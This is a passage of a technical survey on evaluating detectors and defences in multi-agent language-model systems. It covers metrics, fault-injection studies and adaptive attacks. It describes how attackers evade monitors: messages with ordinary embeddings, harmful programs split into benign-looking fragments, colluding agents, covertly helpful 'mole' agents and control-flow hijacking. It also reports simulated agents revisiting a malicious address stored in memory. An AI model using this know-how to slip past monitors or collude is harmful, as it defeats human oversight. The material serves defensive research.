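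## How should a detector of corrupted messages be tested?

Studies so far use different measures to evaluate their methods, and a useless detector can do well on any one of these measures. Some studies report how well a detector separates corrupted agents from healthy ones, some report the attack success rate, and others report how often a method identifies the right component.

| Measure | What it counts | A useless way to score well |
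|---|---|---|
| Recall | Corrupted messages that the detector flags | Flag every message |
| False-alarm rate | Clean messages that the detector flags | Flag nothing |
| Delay | Messages or minutes from the corruption to the alarm | Catch only blatant errors and leave the missed ones out of the average |
| Isolation accuracy | Corrupted runs in which the system names the true source | Always name the component that fails most often in the test |
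| Wrongful blame | Runs in which the system names a healthy component | Never name a component |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that reach their goal | Block all messages |
| Accuracy on clean tasks | Ordinary tasks that the system completes correctly with the defence running | Switch the defence off |

Testers therefore need to report all of these at the same threshold, because a real system can't combine the high recall of a low threshold with the few false alarms on ordinary work of a high one. A sensible procedure is to choose the highest false-alarm rate that operators would accept and measure everything else at that rate. The AUROC is not a substitute, because it includes thresholds that nobody would use in its average. Dubey's monitor, for example, had a fair AUROC on another group's data but caught hardly any failures at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

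### Rare corruption and long runs

If 1% of 10,000 messages are corrupted, a detector with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. If half the messages were corrupted, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Precision and F1 therefore depend on the share of corrupted messages in the test. Readers can calculate the precision for their own traffic from the recall and the false-alarm rate, which don't depend on that share.

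A low rate per message can still be a high rate per task. If a run contains 40 clean messages and the detector flags each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is

```
1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%
```

To limit this chance to 5%, the false-alarm rate per message would have to be about 0.13%. Showing that a detector meets this rate takes about 2,300 independent clean messages, even if it flags none of them. False alarms often cluster in the same runs, so testers should also count the clean runs that contain at least one.

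The same arithmetic can inflate recall. A detector that flags 1% of messages at random would raise an alarm in a third of attacked runs with 40 messages. If testers count every alarm in an attacked run as a success, this detector appears to have 33% recall. They should count an alarm only if it points to the corrupted message or to a later message that the corruption affected.

### Delay and wrongful blame

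If the contract pipeline reports a notice period of thirty days, an alarm is much more useful before the company acts on the report than afterwards. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that prevention requires a response before the harm becomes irreversible. Testers can therefore measure the share of corrupted runs that the detector flags before the first irreversible action. The average delay before detection is less informative because it leaves out missed attacks. A detector that catches 10 of 100 attacks, each after one message, has a shorter average delay than one that catches 90, each after three.

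A detector should also be tested on clean runs to measure how often it blames healthy components. Suppose a system handles 1,000 runs of 40 messages each, and 10 of the runs are attacked. The detector catches eight of the attacks and names the right component in six. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per message, it also raises an alarm in about 328 of the 990 clean runs. If the system removes a component after each alarm, it removes 6 faulty components and about 330 healthy ones. A benchmark that contains only failed runs, such as Who&When, would show six correct diagnoses out of eight but would not measure the wrongful removals in clean runs.

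To score isolation, testers also need to know the true source of the corruption. Microsoft warns that information in a network of agents can pass through chains of unaware agents, which makes an attack hard to trace from any one agent's point of view. Experimenters should therefore record where they introduced the corruption instead of inferring it later from the messages.

### Harm against the time between false alarms

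Recall gives every missed message the same weight. Suppose that, of 100 corrupted messages, 95 contain irrelevant text that costs €100 per message to correct, and five contain a wrong notice period that costs €50,000 per message. A detector that catches only the 95 minor errors has a recall of 95% but allows €250,000 of damage. A detector that catches the five serious errors and 45 of the minor ones has a recall of 50% but allows only €5,000 of damage.

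An attacker who knows a detector's threshold can keep every residual just below it. Recall against such an attacker is zero, so it can't show which detector is better. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) instead proposes plotting the greatest harm that an undetected attack can do against the expected time between false alarms. At any given time between false alarms, the better detector allows less harm.

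In the water tank example, an attacker who controls the level sensor can make the estimate wrong by at most 12√α litres without setting off the chi-squared test, where α is the test's threshold in the earlier formula. We can also calculate the test's false-alarm rate from α.

| Threshold α | Average time between false alarms | Greatest lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 minutes | 24 litres |
| 9 | 6 hours | 36 litres |
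| 16 | 11 days | 48 litres |

Raising the threshold from 9 to 16 makes false alarms more than 40 times rarer but increases the possible error by only a third, so most operators would probably prefer the higher threshold. The CUSUM test with an allowance of 1.5 limits the lasting error to 14.7 litres whatever its false-alarm rate, but a higher CUSUM threshold lets the attacker exceed that limit for longer.

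For a language-model pipeline, testers first have to decide what to measure instead of litres. In the contract pipeline, harm could be the number of days missing from the notice period, or better, the cost to the company of giving notice too late. For an agent that makes payments, harm could be the amount of money the agent sends without permission. For harms that either happen or don't, such as leaking a password, testers can multiply the probability of the harm by its estimated cost. The horizontal axis should probably count clean requests between false alarms, because a system may handle ten requests on one day and a thousand on the next.

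The greatest harm an attacker can do undetected is also harder to find here than for the tank, where an equation gives it. Testers can only search for the most damaging sentence that a detector will accept, and the harm done by the worst one they find is a lower bound on what a better attacker could do.

### Making corrupted messages

Testers can corrupt messages by giving an agent a script, such as an instruction to persuade the other agents of a wrong answer. This agent can answer objections, as a real attacker would. But, as with Huang and colleagues' AutoTransform, testers can't control its errors exactly, and a model may follow the script badly. Agents with the same script may also use similar phrases, so a detector can learn to recognise the script instead of the false content. Testers can check for this by testing the detector on scripts that were left out of its training.

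Testers can also alter an honest agent's message in transit, as AutoInject does, which gives them exact control over the error. However, this error is easier to find and repair than one the agent makes itself. If a program changes the analyst's "ninety" to "thirty", the analyst's own answer is still ninety. Its later messages may contradict the altered one, and asking it again will probably produce the right answer.

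A third method is to inject communication faults, in which messages arrive late, incomplete, twice or not at all. These faults happen in real networks without an attacker, and a program can produce thousands of them. Testing with them doesn't cover an agent's own reasoning errors or an attacker who waits for the most damaging moment.

### How communication faults spread

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a large study of message faults. Drawing on 31 technical standards and earlier studies, it lists the faults a receiving agent might encounter. A message can be late, missing, changed in meaning, incomplete, repeated, out of date or in the wrong format.

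The main experiment used 100 tasks on simulated shopping, administration and forum websites, in software repositories and in a simulated company. Three models each attempted the tasks in three workflows. In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and a final agent makes the decision. The second workflow adds a direct route for the evidence:

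```
planner --> worker --> verifier --> decision
               |                       ^
               +-----------------------+
```

In the third workflow, a supervisor gives the worker its task and judges the evidence that comes back. Zhou and colleagues call the second workflow "Flat", but it differs from the flat systems that Huang and colleagues tested.

A program intercepted messages between sender and recipient and introduced one of six faults, or left the message unchanged in the clean runs. With three repetitions, Zhou and colleagues planned 18,900 runs, 16,200 of them with a fault. They excluded 318 of those 16,200 because the run ended before the chosen message. Including them could have penalized a detector for missing a fault that never occurred.

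They also compared each faulty run with a clean run of the same task:

```
loss = (runs that fail with the fault but succeed without it)
       / (runs that succeed without it)
```

This comparison matters because agents often fail even when there is no fault. The loss was about 97% in the sequential and supervised workflows, but 37% to 62% in the two-route workflow, depending on the model. Switching models made at most 4.5% of failed runs in a matched set succeed, while switching to the two-route workflow made 19% to 27% succeed.

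The size of this advantage depends on where the experimenters put the faults. Five of the six faults affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, while the direct route carried a copy made before the fault. When a fault came earlier, both routes depended on the same damaged information, so the second route made almost no difference. In a smaller test, the two-route workflow succeeded in all 18 runs when the fault affected one route and in none when it affected both.

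The stage at which a message disappears also affects whether the system can recover. In the administration tasks, an agent repeatedly reads tables from a website. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs in which DeepSeek V4 Flash lost one of these readings in a workflow without a second route. The agent obtained another table in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs in which it did not obtain another table failed. When the final evidence went missing instead, the agent had already finished reading the website, and none of the runs recovered.

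No single fault was the most harmful in every kind of task. In the two-route workflow, changing the meaning of the evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software runs. Removing part of the evidence caused 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software runs to fail. A test that used only one kind of fault or task could therefore give the wrong idea of which messages most need protection.

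The most useful result for testing detectors concerns silent failures, in which a run continues with no immediate sign of trouble and later fails. Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, about two-thirds of the total, and 20.7% of these were silent. The share varied greatly between faults.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrives with part of its content missing | 76.2% |
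| Evidence arrives with a changed meaning | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives instead of the new one | 10.0% |
| The request to the worker never arrives | 2.3% |
| The evidence never arrives or misses its deadline | 0% |

Lost and late messages are easy to detect because the recipient is left waiting. If a test consists mostly of these, even a simple timer will have high recall. The remaining problem is readable messages with wrong or incomplete content, and adding a second route does little to solve it. Silent failures occurred in 17.6% of runs in the sequential workflow and 16.6% of runs in the workflow with two routes.

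The failure rates don't show how often the final answers were wrong, because some tasks required supporting evidence as well as a correct answer. In one forum task, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence, and the final answer was still correct. Zhou and colleagues counted this as a failure, which is reasonable if someone needs to check the answer later.

A successful result can also hide an error along the way. In a separate test of protective measures, the two-route workflow completed every faulty run successfully, although an agent had accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of them. A tester who looked only at the final results would conclude that the faults had no effect. Checking the evidence and fetching it again removed these recorded errors, and in the sequential workflow it also rescued runs that would have failed. This repair stopped working in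 the sequential workflow when the same fault damaged the replacement evidence, so a test that corrupts only one message can make a repair method look more reliable than it is.

Network faults are also a poor substitute for content faults in tests. Of 3,600 runs with lower-level faults, such as lost or corrupted packets, 36% showed no recorded symptom in the agents' messages, and corrupted packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message. The same network delay could appear to the agents as a late message or a timeout, and a timeout could have several causes. A detector that sees only the agents' messages may therefore be unable to identify the underlying network fault.

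### How long a test should last

Most of these tests end when the task does, but an agent that keeps a memory can store a corrupted message and use it much later. Emergence AI, a New York AI-agent company, began an experiment on 29 June 2026 that shows this problem. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes eight simulated towns of ten agents each, all starting in the same state. In seven towns all the agents used one model, and in the eighth they used different ones. The agents could send messages, vote, run code and transfer money, and they remembered earlier events.

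On the fourth day, the researchers began sending the agents messages that linked to a malicious page offering free credit and code to run. A later wave put the harmful instructions directly into the messages. According to Inc. Russia, the town that used Grok had already run out of energy and ended on the fourth day, and agents in all seven remaining towns recognised the threat and warned others. Some of them still interacted with the content, and in several cases agents saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. Techno-Science reports that one agent went back to the malicious address about 46 hours after the attack ended, while Inc. Russia reports only that it tried to.

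The experiment supports measuring what agents do after an alarm, and doing so for days rather than minutes. A test that counted only warnings would have recorded the attack as detected in all seven towns, and one that ended with the attack would have missed the later return to the address.

A second attack, on the tenth day, is another reason to keep measuring after an alarm. The researchers sent a forged memo claiming that human legislators were planning to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town. Agents using DeepSeek published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false story continued to circulate, so the memo could still mislead other agents after the correction.

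The 46-hour figure comes from news reports of one event in a company's own experiment, in an environment that the researchers had built to expose weaknesses. It doesn't show how often stored content returns or how long it usually takes. The platform's paper, *Emergence World* (2026), appeared in June, before this experiment could have produced results. The news reports also differ on basic facts. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven towns instead of eight.

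A simple calculation shows why the length of a test matters. If agents return to a stored address after an average of 46 hours, and are equally likely to do so at any moment, a test that continued for one hour after the attack would capture about 2% of these returns. A full day would capture 41%, and five days 93%.

A longer test helps only if the agents are working, since an idle agent never retrieves its memories. Testers can save time by giving agents many tasks after the attack that should make them retrieve the stored content. They can also search the agents' memories as soon as the attack ends. In the simulated towns, such a search could have found the malicious address long before the agent went back to it.

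Searching works less well when the stored text looks harmless. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which presents a defence for agents' memories, describes poisoned items that resemble ordinary preferences or notes about a task. They cause harm only when an agent retrieves them for a later decision, or when they enter a shared memory and another agent uses them. In the contract pipeline, the note "this supplier accepts thirty days" might do nothing until someone asks about that supplier months later, so a test needs to include that later question.

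Some newer benchmarks include attacks that activate after a delay. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools over long tasks, has nine families of attacks with delayed activation, fourteen that develop in stages and only three that consist of a single step, though a family can belong to several of these groups. The evidence of an attack may be spread over a harmless opening, a gradual escalation and a later change in the agent's permissions, so a detector that scores each message separately may miss the attack.

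### What published evaluations leave out

Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations and benchmarks for their review. They identified four unsolved problems: separating the effects of interaction from the weaknesses of individual agents, designing metrics that researchers can compare, reusing benchmarks on different systems, and testing systems that agents can join or leave.

When a multi-agent system gives a false answer, testers can check whether interaction between its components caused the error by removing the interaction and repeating the attack. Suppose a forged contract makes the contract pipeline report thirty days in 60% of runs. The testers then give the forged passage to the analyst alone. If the analyst also answers "thirty" 60% of the time, its own weakness explains the pipeline's error rate. If it is wrong only 20% of the time, the other components are making the attack more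 effective. If it is wrong 90% of the time, they are helping to stop the attack. Without this comparison, testers may put a detector on the channels when the analyst itself needs repair.

This method doesn't work for every attack. Two agents that secretly cooperate to win a vote must communicate, so removing their interaction also removes the attack. Testers could instead compare the cooperating agents with two that are equally wrong but act independently.

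Yang and colleagues also point out that changing a system's design often alters several features at once. For example, adding a central coordinator can change which agents communicate, what they remember and which of them can use powerful tools. If a detector then performs better, the new arrangement of channels may not be the reason. Yang and colleagues recommend changing one feature at a time where possible and reporting any others that change with it.

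A test should also state what the attacker controls. Yang and colleagues distinguish attackers who supply outside content, use the system as ordinary users, control one or more agents, or control shared infrastructure such as the message router. An attacker who controls the infrastructure could control the telemetry that a detector relies on. Good results against forged documents would therefore be weak evidence of how well the detector would perform against such an attacker, because the telemetry could be false.

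Many evaluations also keep the agents, channels and permissions fixed during a run, while a deployed system may create agents or give them new powers as it works. These changes can invalidate claims about how many malicious agents a system can withstand. If one of seven agents is malicious, a method that needs an honest majority should be safe. But if that agent can create five copies of itself, six of the twelve agents are malicious and honest agents are no longer a majority. A test with seven fixed agents would not reveal this, so testers also need to check who can add agents and whether new agents get a vote.

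## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

A test with fixed agents usually has fixed attacks too. The testers collect attack prompts, run them against each detector and count how many succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that such tests make strong defences look easier to build than they are, because a real attacker can study the defence and try again. Its researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, and broke or seriously weakened 12 well-known defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules).

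An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack around it. Every detector assumes something about what attacks look like, so the attacker can choose an attack that violates those assumptions and rarely has to defeat the detector's calculations. Researchers have tested how several kinds of detector perform when their assumptions fail, and have proposed fixes.

### When harmful messages have ordinary embeddings

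SAIGuard, BlindGuard, G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN all rely on the assumption that corrupted messages have unusual embeddings. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, argue that earlier tests overstated how safe this assumption is. The malicious agents in those tests often wrote highly persuasive messages, while the honest agents wrote short statements about the task, so a detector could score well by detecting the difference in style.

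They support this with a short proof. Let s(h) be the score that a detector gives to an embedding h, and suppose it accepts the message if the score is zero or more. Suppose also that every clean embedding scores at least γ, and that moving an embedding by a distance d changes its score by at most L × d. A message at distance d from a clean one then has a score of

```
s(h) ≥ γ − L d
```

so the detector accepts every message with d ≤ γ/L. If γ is 2 and L is 4, any message within half a unit of a clean one gets through, whatever it says.

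Zhang and colleagues add that training on obvious attacks tends to produce a large γ and therefore a wide accepted region. A large γ alone doesn't guarantee a wide region, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both γ and L by ten and leaves γ/L unchanged. The underlying point is still sound, because if all the attacks in the training data lie far from the clean messages, nothing in the training forces the detector to draw its boundary close to the clean messages. The proof doesn't show that the accepted region contains any harmful messages, and experiments would have to test that.

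The experiments used three attacks. In one, the malicious agent changes its position gradually over several rounds. In another, most of its message is ordinary and only a short part is harmful. The third makes honest agents disagree, so that their embeddings spread out. In the second attack, the average cosine distance between malicious and honest messages was 0.156, while honest agents that disagreed were 0.162 apart. A detector sensitive enough to flag the attacker by distance would therefore flag honest disagreement too.

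The table shows how often groups of agents running Llama 3.1 8B answered general-knowledge questions correctly.

| Defence | No attack | Obvious attack | Average of the three subtler attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 21.4% | 38.8% |
| G-Safeguard | 68.0% | 42.4% | 39.3% |
| GUARDIAN | 67.0% | 34.2% | 32.6% |
| Confidence scores | 68.0% | 62.4% | 52.7% |

The subtler attacks do less damage to an undefended group, so the useful comparison is with the first row. G-Safeguard's benefit fell from 21 percentage points to half a point. GUARDIAN's 13-point benefit became a loss, probably because it removed honest agents. But the result depends on the model and the task. With Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, accuracy under the subtler attacks was 80.6% without a defence, 89.3% with G-Safeguard and 87.1% with GUARDIAN.

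The last row of the table shows the proposed repair. It ignores the embedding and measures how sure the model was of its words using token entropy, the signal that Mason and Anand tested. It averages the k highest entropies in a message, so a few uncertain words can lower the confidence score of a long message. The system then either withholds low-scoring messages or attaches the score and tells the recipient to give doubtful messages less weight.

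Confidence scores helped against all three subtler attacks, but their benefit also shrank, from 41 points against the obvious attack to 14, and to less than 7 against the attack that spreads disagreement. The scores also became worse at separating malicious from honest agents as the agents talked, falling from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third on a scale where 0.5 appears to mean guessing. This happened because honest agents had begun to repeat the attacker's claims. Withholding doubtful messages from the start kept the third-round score at 0.75. Fewer channels between agents also slowed the spread. The attack succeeded 48% of the time when every agent could communicate with every other, and 16% of the time in the sparsest network.

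This repair requires the model's token probabilities as well as the text of its message. Zhang and colleagues calculated entropy from the raw outputs of two open models they ran themselves, and from the token probabilities that the provider's interface returns for GPT-4o-mini. The method can't work with a provider that returns only text, or with another company's agent that sends only its finished message. The monitor also has to get the probabilities from the software that runs the model, because an agent that an attacker controls could report false ones.

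The three attacks were designed to evade embeddings, not to raise the attacker's confidence score. The repair passed this test, but the results don't show how it would do against an attacker who targeted confidence. Mason and Anand found lower entropy for invented citations than for real ones, which gives some reason to worry.

### When no single message is harmful

Many monitors check one message or tool call at a time, so they can classify every message correctly and still miss an attack spread across several. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, studied attacks in which several agents each contribute a harmless-looking fragment and the last agent combines the fragments into a harmful program.

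They prove a limit on what such a monitor can do. Let P be the distribution of what it sees in clean messages, and Q the distribution of what it sees in the attacker's fragments. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. "The monitor raises an alarm" is one such event, so

```
recall − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)
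```

If the distance is 0.05, a monitor that flags 5% of clean messages can flag at most 10% of the fragments, however capable its underlying model is. This is a statistical version of the undetectable attack in control engineering, where the readings match those of some normal run. The limit still applies when the monitor checks every fragment. With three fragments, the same monitor would raise an alarm in at most 30% of attacked runs, and in about 14% of clean runs if its false alarms were independent.

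The limit matters only if attackers can make their fragments look ordinary, and the experiments suggest that they can. AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, comes with a trained prompt-injection detector. When Hu and Wang only split the attack into fragments, this detector still had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. When each fragment also resembled normal tool output, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing. Joining the fragments into one long text didn't raise it. A monitor separated attacks from clean runs perfectly by scoring whether the fragments could be grouped and ordered into a single object.

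A second experiment shows more precisely what a monitor needs access to. Each monitor had a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate and was tested on 50 attacks that always succeeded when there was no defence.

| What the monitor used | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Each message separately | 0 of 50 |
| All the messages as written | 0 of 50 |
| All the messages, with standard decoding programs | 0 of 50 |
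| All the messages, with a language model's attempts to reconstruct the program | 6 of 50 |
| AgentDojo's detector, applied to the whole run | 10 of 50 |
| The combined program, decoded by a monitor that knew the type of encoding | 50 of 50 |

Giving the monitor more messages helped little unless it could also convert them into the form in which the harm was visible. The language model in the fourth row, DeepSeek V4 Flash, flagged 76% of the attacked runs as suspicious, but it also flagged 34% of the clean ones and rarely recovered the program. The monitor in the last row was given the type of encoding in advance, which a real defender usually wouldn't have. Hu and Wang present it as an upper limit on what monitoring could achieve, not as a defence to deploy.

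They also tested a monitor that had no such knowledge and had learned only from clean runs. It looked for signs of program code in the combined text. Its average AUROC was 0.874, but its recall was only 25% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It would also be useless in a system that writes software. When the clean runs included ordinary programming work, its AUROC fell to 0.090, which means it nearly always ranked honest code as more suspicious than the attack.

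A program must be in working form before a computer can run it, so it is probably better to check the program just before it runs than to check the messages that lead up to it. Harm in ordinary language may have no equivalent point at which to check. Suppose one agent in the contract pipeline reports that the company's standard notice period is thirty days, and another reports that this supplier signed the standard contract. Both statements are true, but a later amendment raised the period to ninety days. The error appears only when the analyst combines them, and a checker can find it only by comparing the conclusion with the amendment. When Hu and Wang replaced the harmful program with a harmful instruction in ordinary language, a strict version of their clean-trained monitor had an AUROC of 0.406, compared with 0.956 for code. They leave open how to handle this kind of attack and attackers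 who adapt fully to the monitor.

### When attackers cooperate

A group of agents can often outvote or refute one dishonest member. Two dishonest members who support each other are harder to counter because their agreement looks like independent evidence. *GroupGuard* (2026) argues that methods that examine agents one at a time have difficulty detecting covert cooperation, such as agents that endorse one another's claims in turn.

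*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much cooperation helps the attackers. Groups of five agents, two of them malicious, discussed a question for three rounds and then voted. In the independent attack, the two malicious agents argued separately for the same wrong answer. In the cooperative attack, each one took account of what the other had said.

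Cooperation between attackers reduced average accuracy from 35.7% to 30.3% and raised the attack success rate from 61.4% to 67.2% across three datasets and three models. GPT-5-Nano accounted for nearly three-quarters of the drop in accuracy, losing 11.6 percentage points, while Qwen-Plus lost 3.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 1.2. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy had little room to fall because independent attackers had already reduced it to 18%.

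The next table gives the accuracy with each defence, averaged over the same datasets and models. In ARGUS, an additional agent inspects and corrects messages.

| Defence | Independent attackers | Cooperating attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| Challenger and Inspector | 47.7% | 43.3% |
| ARGUS | 49.3% | 47.7% |
| BlindGuard | 55.9% | 48.2% |
| G-Safeguard | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| STAR | 70.0% | 69.6% |

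BlindGuard lost the most when attackers cooperated, as one would expect, because it looks for agents unlike the rest of their group. In a group of five, two agents that echo each other are less unusual. G-Safeguard did slightly better against cooperating attackers, perhaps because their mutual support resembled the labelled attacks in its training.

STAR, the defence that Luo and colleagues propose, judges sentences instead of agents. A language model reads each response, decides whether each sentence is true, states its confidence and writes a correction for any sentence it considers false. An agent's suspicion score is

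```
Ω = sum of the confidence scores of its false sentences
```

If Ω exceeds a threshold, STAR adds the corrections to the agent's message and excludes the agent from the final vote. In one example, an agent wrote two true sentences about why a band needed electricity and then drew a false conclusion. STAR identified the conclusion as the error, but with a confidence of only 0.4. Because Ω is a sum, a long honest answer with several doubtful sentences could score higher than a short answer with one serious lie.

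The corrections contributed most to accuracy. Against cooperating attackers, accuracy was 69.6% with the full method, 62.7% when suspicious agents could still vote, and 42.5% without the corrections. This suggests that STAR succeeds largely because its verifier can answer general-knowledge questions correctly. In the contract pipeline, the verifier would need the contract itself, and could still misread it the same way the other agents did.

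STAR found more than 70% of the malicious agents with every dataset and model. This figure, which Luo and colleagues call detection accuracy, is recall, so it doesn't count honest agents that STAR wrongly excluded. The malicious agents adapted to each other but not to the verifier, which leaves open how many false sentences they could have gotten it to accept.

### When a malicious agent seems helpful

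In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied malicious agents that stay polite, keep to their roles and appear to contribute. Such an agent may recommend a defensible but inferior solution, shift the discussion to a slightly different question, present false information as common knowledge, or slow the group down with unnecessary detail.

Groups without a leader succeeded on 84% of programming tasks when all the agents were honest, but on only 51% when a malicious agent shifted the discussion to a different problem. In a separate test of this attack, accuracy fell from 56% to 31% as the group grew from three agents to six, so adding honest agents did not dilute the malicious one's influence. Delay hardly affected the answers, but it increased the group's token use on general-knowledge questions by 68%. A test that measured only correct answers would have missed this increase,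 which raises the system owner's bill.

The proposed detector, AgentXposed, borrows from psychology. A language model reads what each agent writes and scores it from 1 to 10 on the six traits of HEXACO, a model of human personality that includes honesty and humility. The detector compares the scores with those from the beginning of the task:

```
Δ = average of |current score − initial score| over the six traits
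```

Δ is a kind of residual, with the agent's own earlier behaviour as the reference. If Δ exceeds 1, AgentXposed asks the agent a series of questions, each based on the agent's previous answers. The questions follow the Reid technique, which police interrogators use to find hidden intentions.

The table gives the results for groups with a central coordinator.

| What the malicious agent does | Precision | Recall | F1 |
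|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a worse solution | 81.1% | 75.0% | 77.9% |
| Shifts the question | 77.5% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| Presents false information as established | 76.8% | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Delays the group | 75.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |

F1 was above 89% against two undisguised attacks, one of which used agents with openly manipulative personalities. Concealment therefore reduced F1 by at least 11 percentage points, and by more than 22 for the agent that only caused delay. Xie and colleagues tested detection only on records of general-knowledge questions, although the attacks had done more harm in programming and biography writing.

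It is unclear how much the theory of personality contributes. HEXACO did better than two other personality models in every comparison, but a stronger test would compare it with a language model that simply looks for suspicious behaviour. The method is also weak against an agent that behaves badly from its first message, because its baseline is already bad and its later scores may hardly change. The malicious agents in these tests had not prepared for the questions, but an attacker who knew the method could.

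Xie and colleagues then compared two ways of handling the agent that recommends worse solutions. Removing it raised accuracy by about 10 points in several settings, but lowered accuracy on programming tasks in every type of group. Reminding the agent of its proper role helped less overall, but raised programming accuracy by 2 to 4 points. They suggest that programming benefits from having more agents, so losing one lowers accuracy more than its bad advice does.

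### When a harmful step seems to serve the task

Some defences ask a language model whether each message or action serves the user's original request. LlamaFirewall, Meta's security software for agents, includes such a check. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can get past these checks even when an advanced model performs them. The attacks use harmful content to control which agents the system calls and what it asks them to do.

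They give three reasons for the failure. A useful system has to let its agents take steps that nobody planned, which is also what an attacker wants. Definitions such as "likely to further the objective" are too vague to separate legitimate unplanned steps from malicious ones. And the checker usually sees only part of what is happening. If the analyst in the contract pipeline asks to email a contract to an outside lawyer, the request can look the same whether it is a sensible way to answer a difficult question or the result of an instruction in a forged document.

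Their replacement, ControlValve, adapts a method that protects ordinary software from attackers who try to make it run its instructions in the wrong order. Before the work begins, a language model lists which agents and tools may call which others, and writes a rule for each permitted call. For the contract pipeline, the list might be

```
RETRIEVER → ANALYST, CHECKER
ANALYST   → CHECKER
CHECKER   → WRITER
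WRITER    → EMAIL     (only to the employee who asked)
```

If a forged contract leads the analyst to call the email tool, the system blocks the call because it isn't on the list. No model judges the request at this stage, so how convincing it is makes no difference.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the remaining weakness. An ordinary program enforces the list of calls, but a language model still judges whether each permitted call obeys its rule. A language model also writes the list and the rules before the system reads any untrusted content. An attacker therefore can't influence them through a document, but the model may make the rules too loose, and an attacker can then exploit the gap for the rest of the task.

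Restricting calls also doesn't detect false content. If the analyst tells the checker "thirty days", the analyst is making a permitted call in the usual order, so the wrong figure goes through. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that defences which control actions don't prevent harms that consist only of text, such as a misleading summary. They add that some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted content, such as adding meeting requests from a user's email to a calendar. Blocking all such actions would make the agent useless for the task, and a user asked to approve each one may approve them all without reading them.

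### Running a fair adaptive test

Narisetty and colleagues also set out how to test such a defence. In their test, the attacker controls at least one source of untrusted content, knows the whole system including the defence, and can revise the attack after seeing what happens. The attacker can't change the models or the program that enforces the rules. The testers measure how often attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the system still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much extra computing the defence needs.

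They applied this procedure to Progent, a defence that checks every tool call against a set of rules. Like ControlValve, it controls actions from outside the model, but a language model can update Progent's rules during the task. Their adaptive attack targeted this rule-updating model because it was the part of the defence that text might influence. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and handled tasks in banking, Slack and an office workspace. The last two columns show the results with Progent on.

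| | No defence, standard attack | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: attacks that succeed | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack: attacks that succeed | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace: attacks that succeed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average: attacks that succeed | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average: user tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The defence held, but Narisetty and colleagues did not try the adaptive attack on the undefended system. They suspect that the wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model also made the instruction less persuasive to the agent. If so, the low success rate reflects a weak attack as well as a strong defence, and running the attack without the defence would have shown how much each contributed. The workspace tasks provide no evidence about the defence, since even the undefended agent ignored every attack there.

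They repeated the whole study three times and found little variation, but each repetition used the same eight user tasks from each area, so the repetitions don't show whether the result would hold on other tasks. The work has not been peer reviewed, and LaunchSafe, the company behind it, bases its products on this type of defence.

A fair test also has to state how many attempts the attacker gets, because the success rate for a single attempt can badly understate the risk from a persistent attacker. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, against adaptive prompt injection in programming tasks. The attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed 99% of the time, so some tasks were evidently harder to attack than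 others.

The choice of attack matters as much as the number of attempts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. With Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Some defences that had done best against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones, so a ranking based on fixed attacks can lead a company to choose the wrong defence. The attackers could see only the outcomes of their attempts, and an attacker with access to the inside of the defence might do better.

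If the testers try many attacks and report only the most successful one, some of its success may be luck, so in fairness to the defender they should repeat that attack on new tasks. They should also set the detector's threshold before the test begins. If the defender may adjust it after seeing the attacks, the attacker should get another turn.

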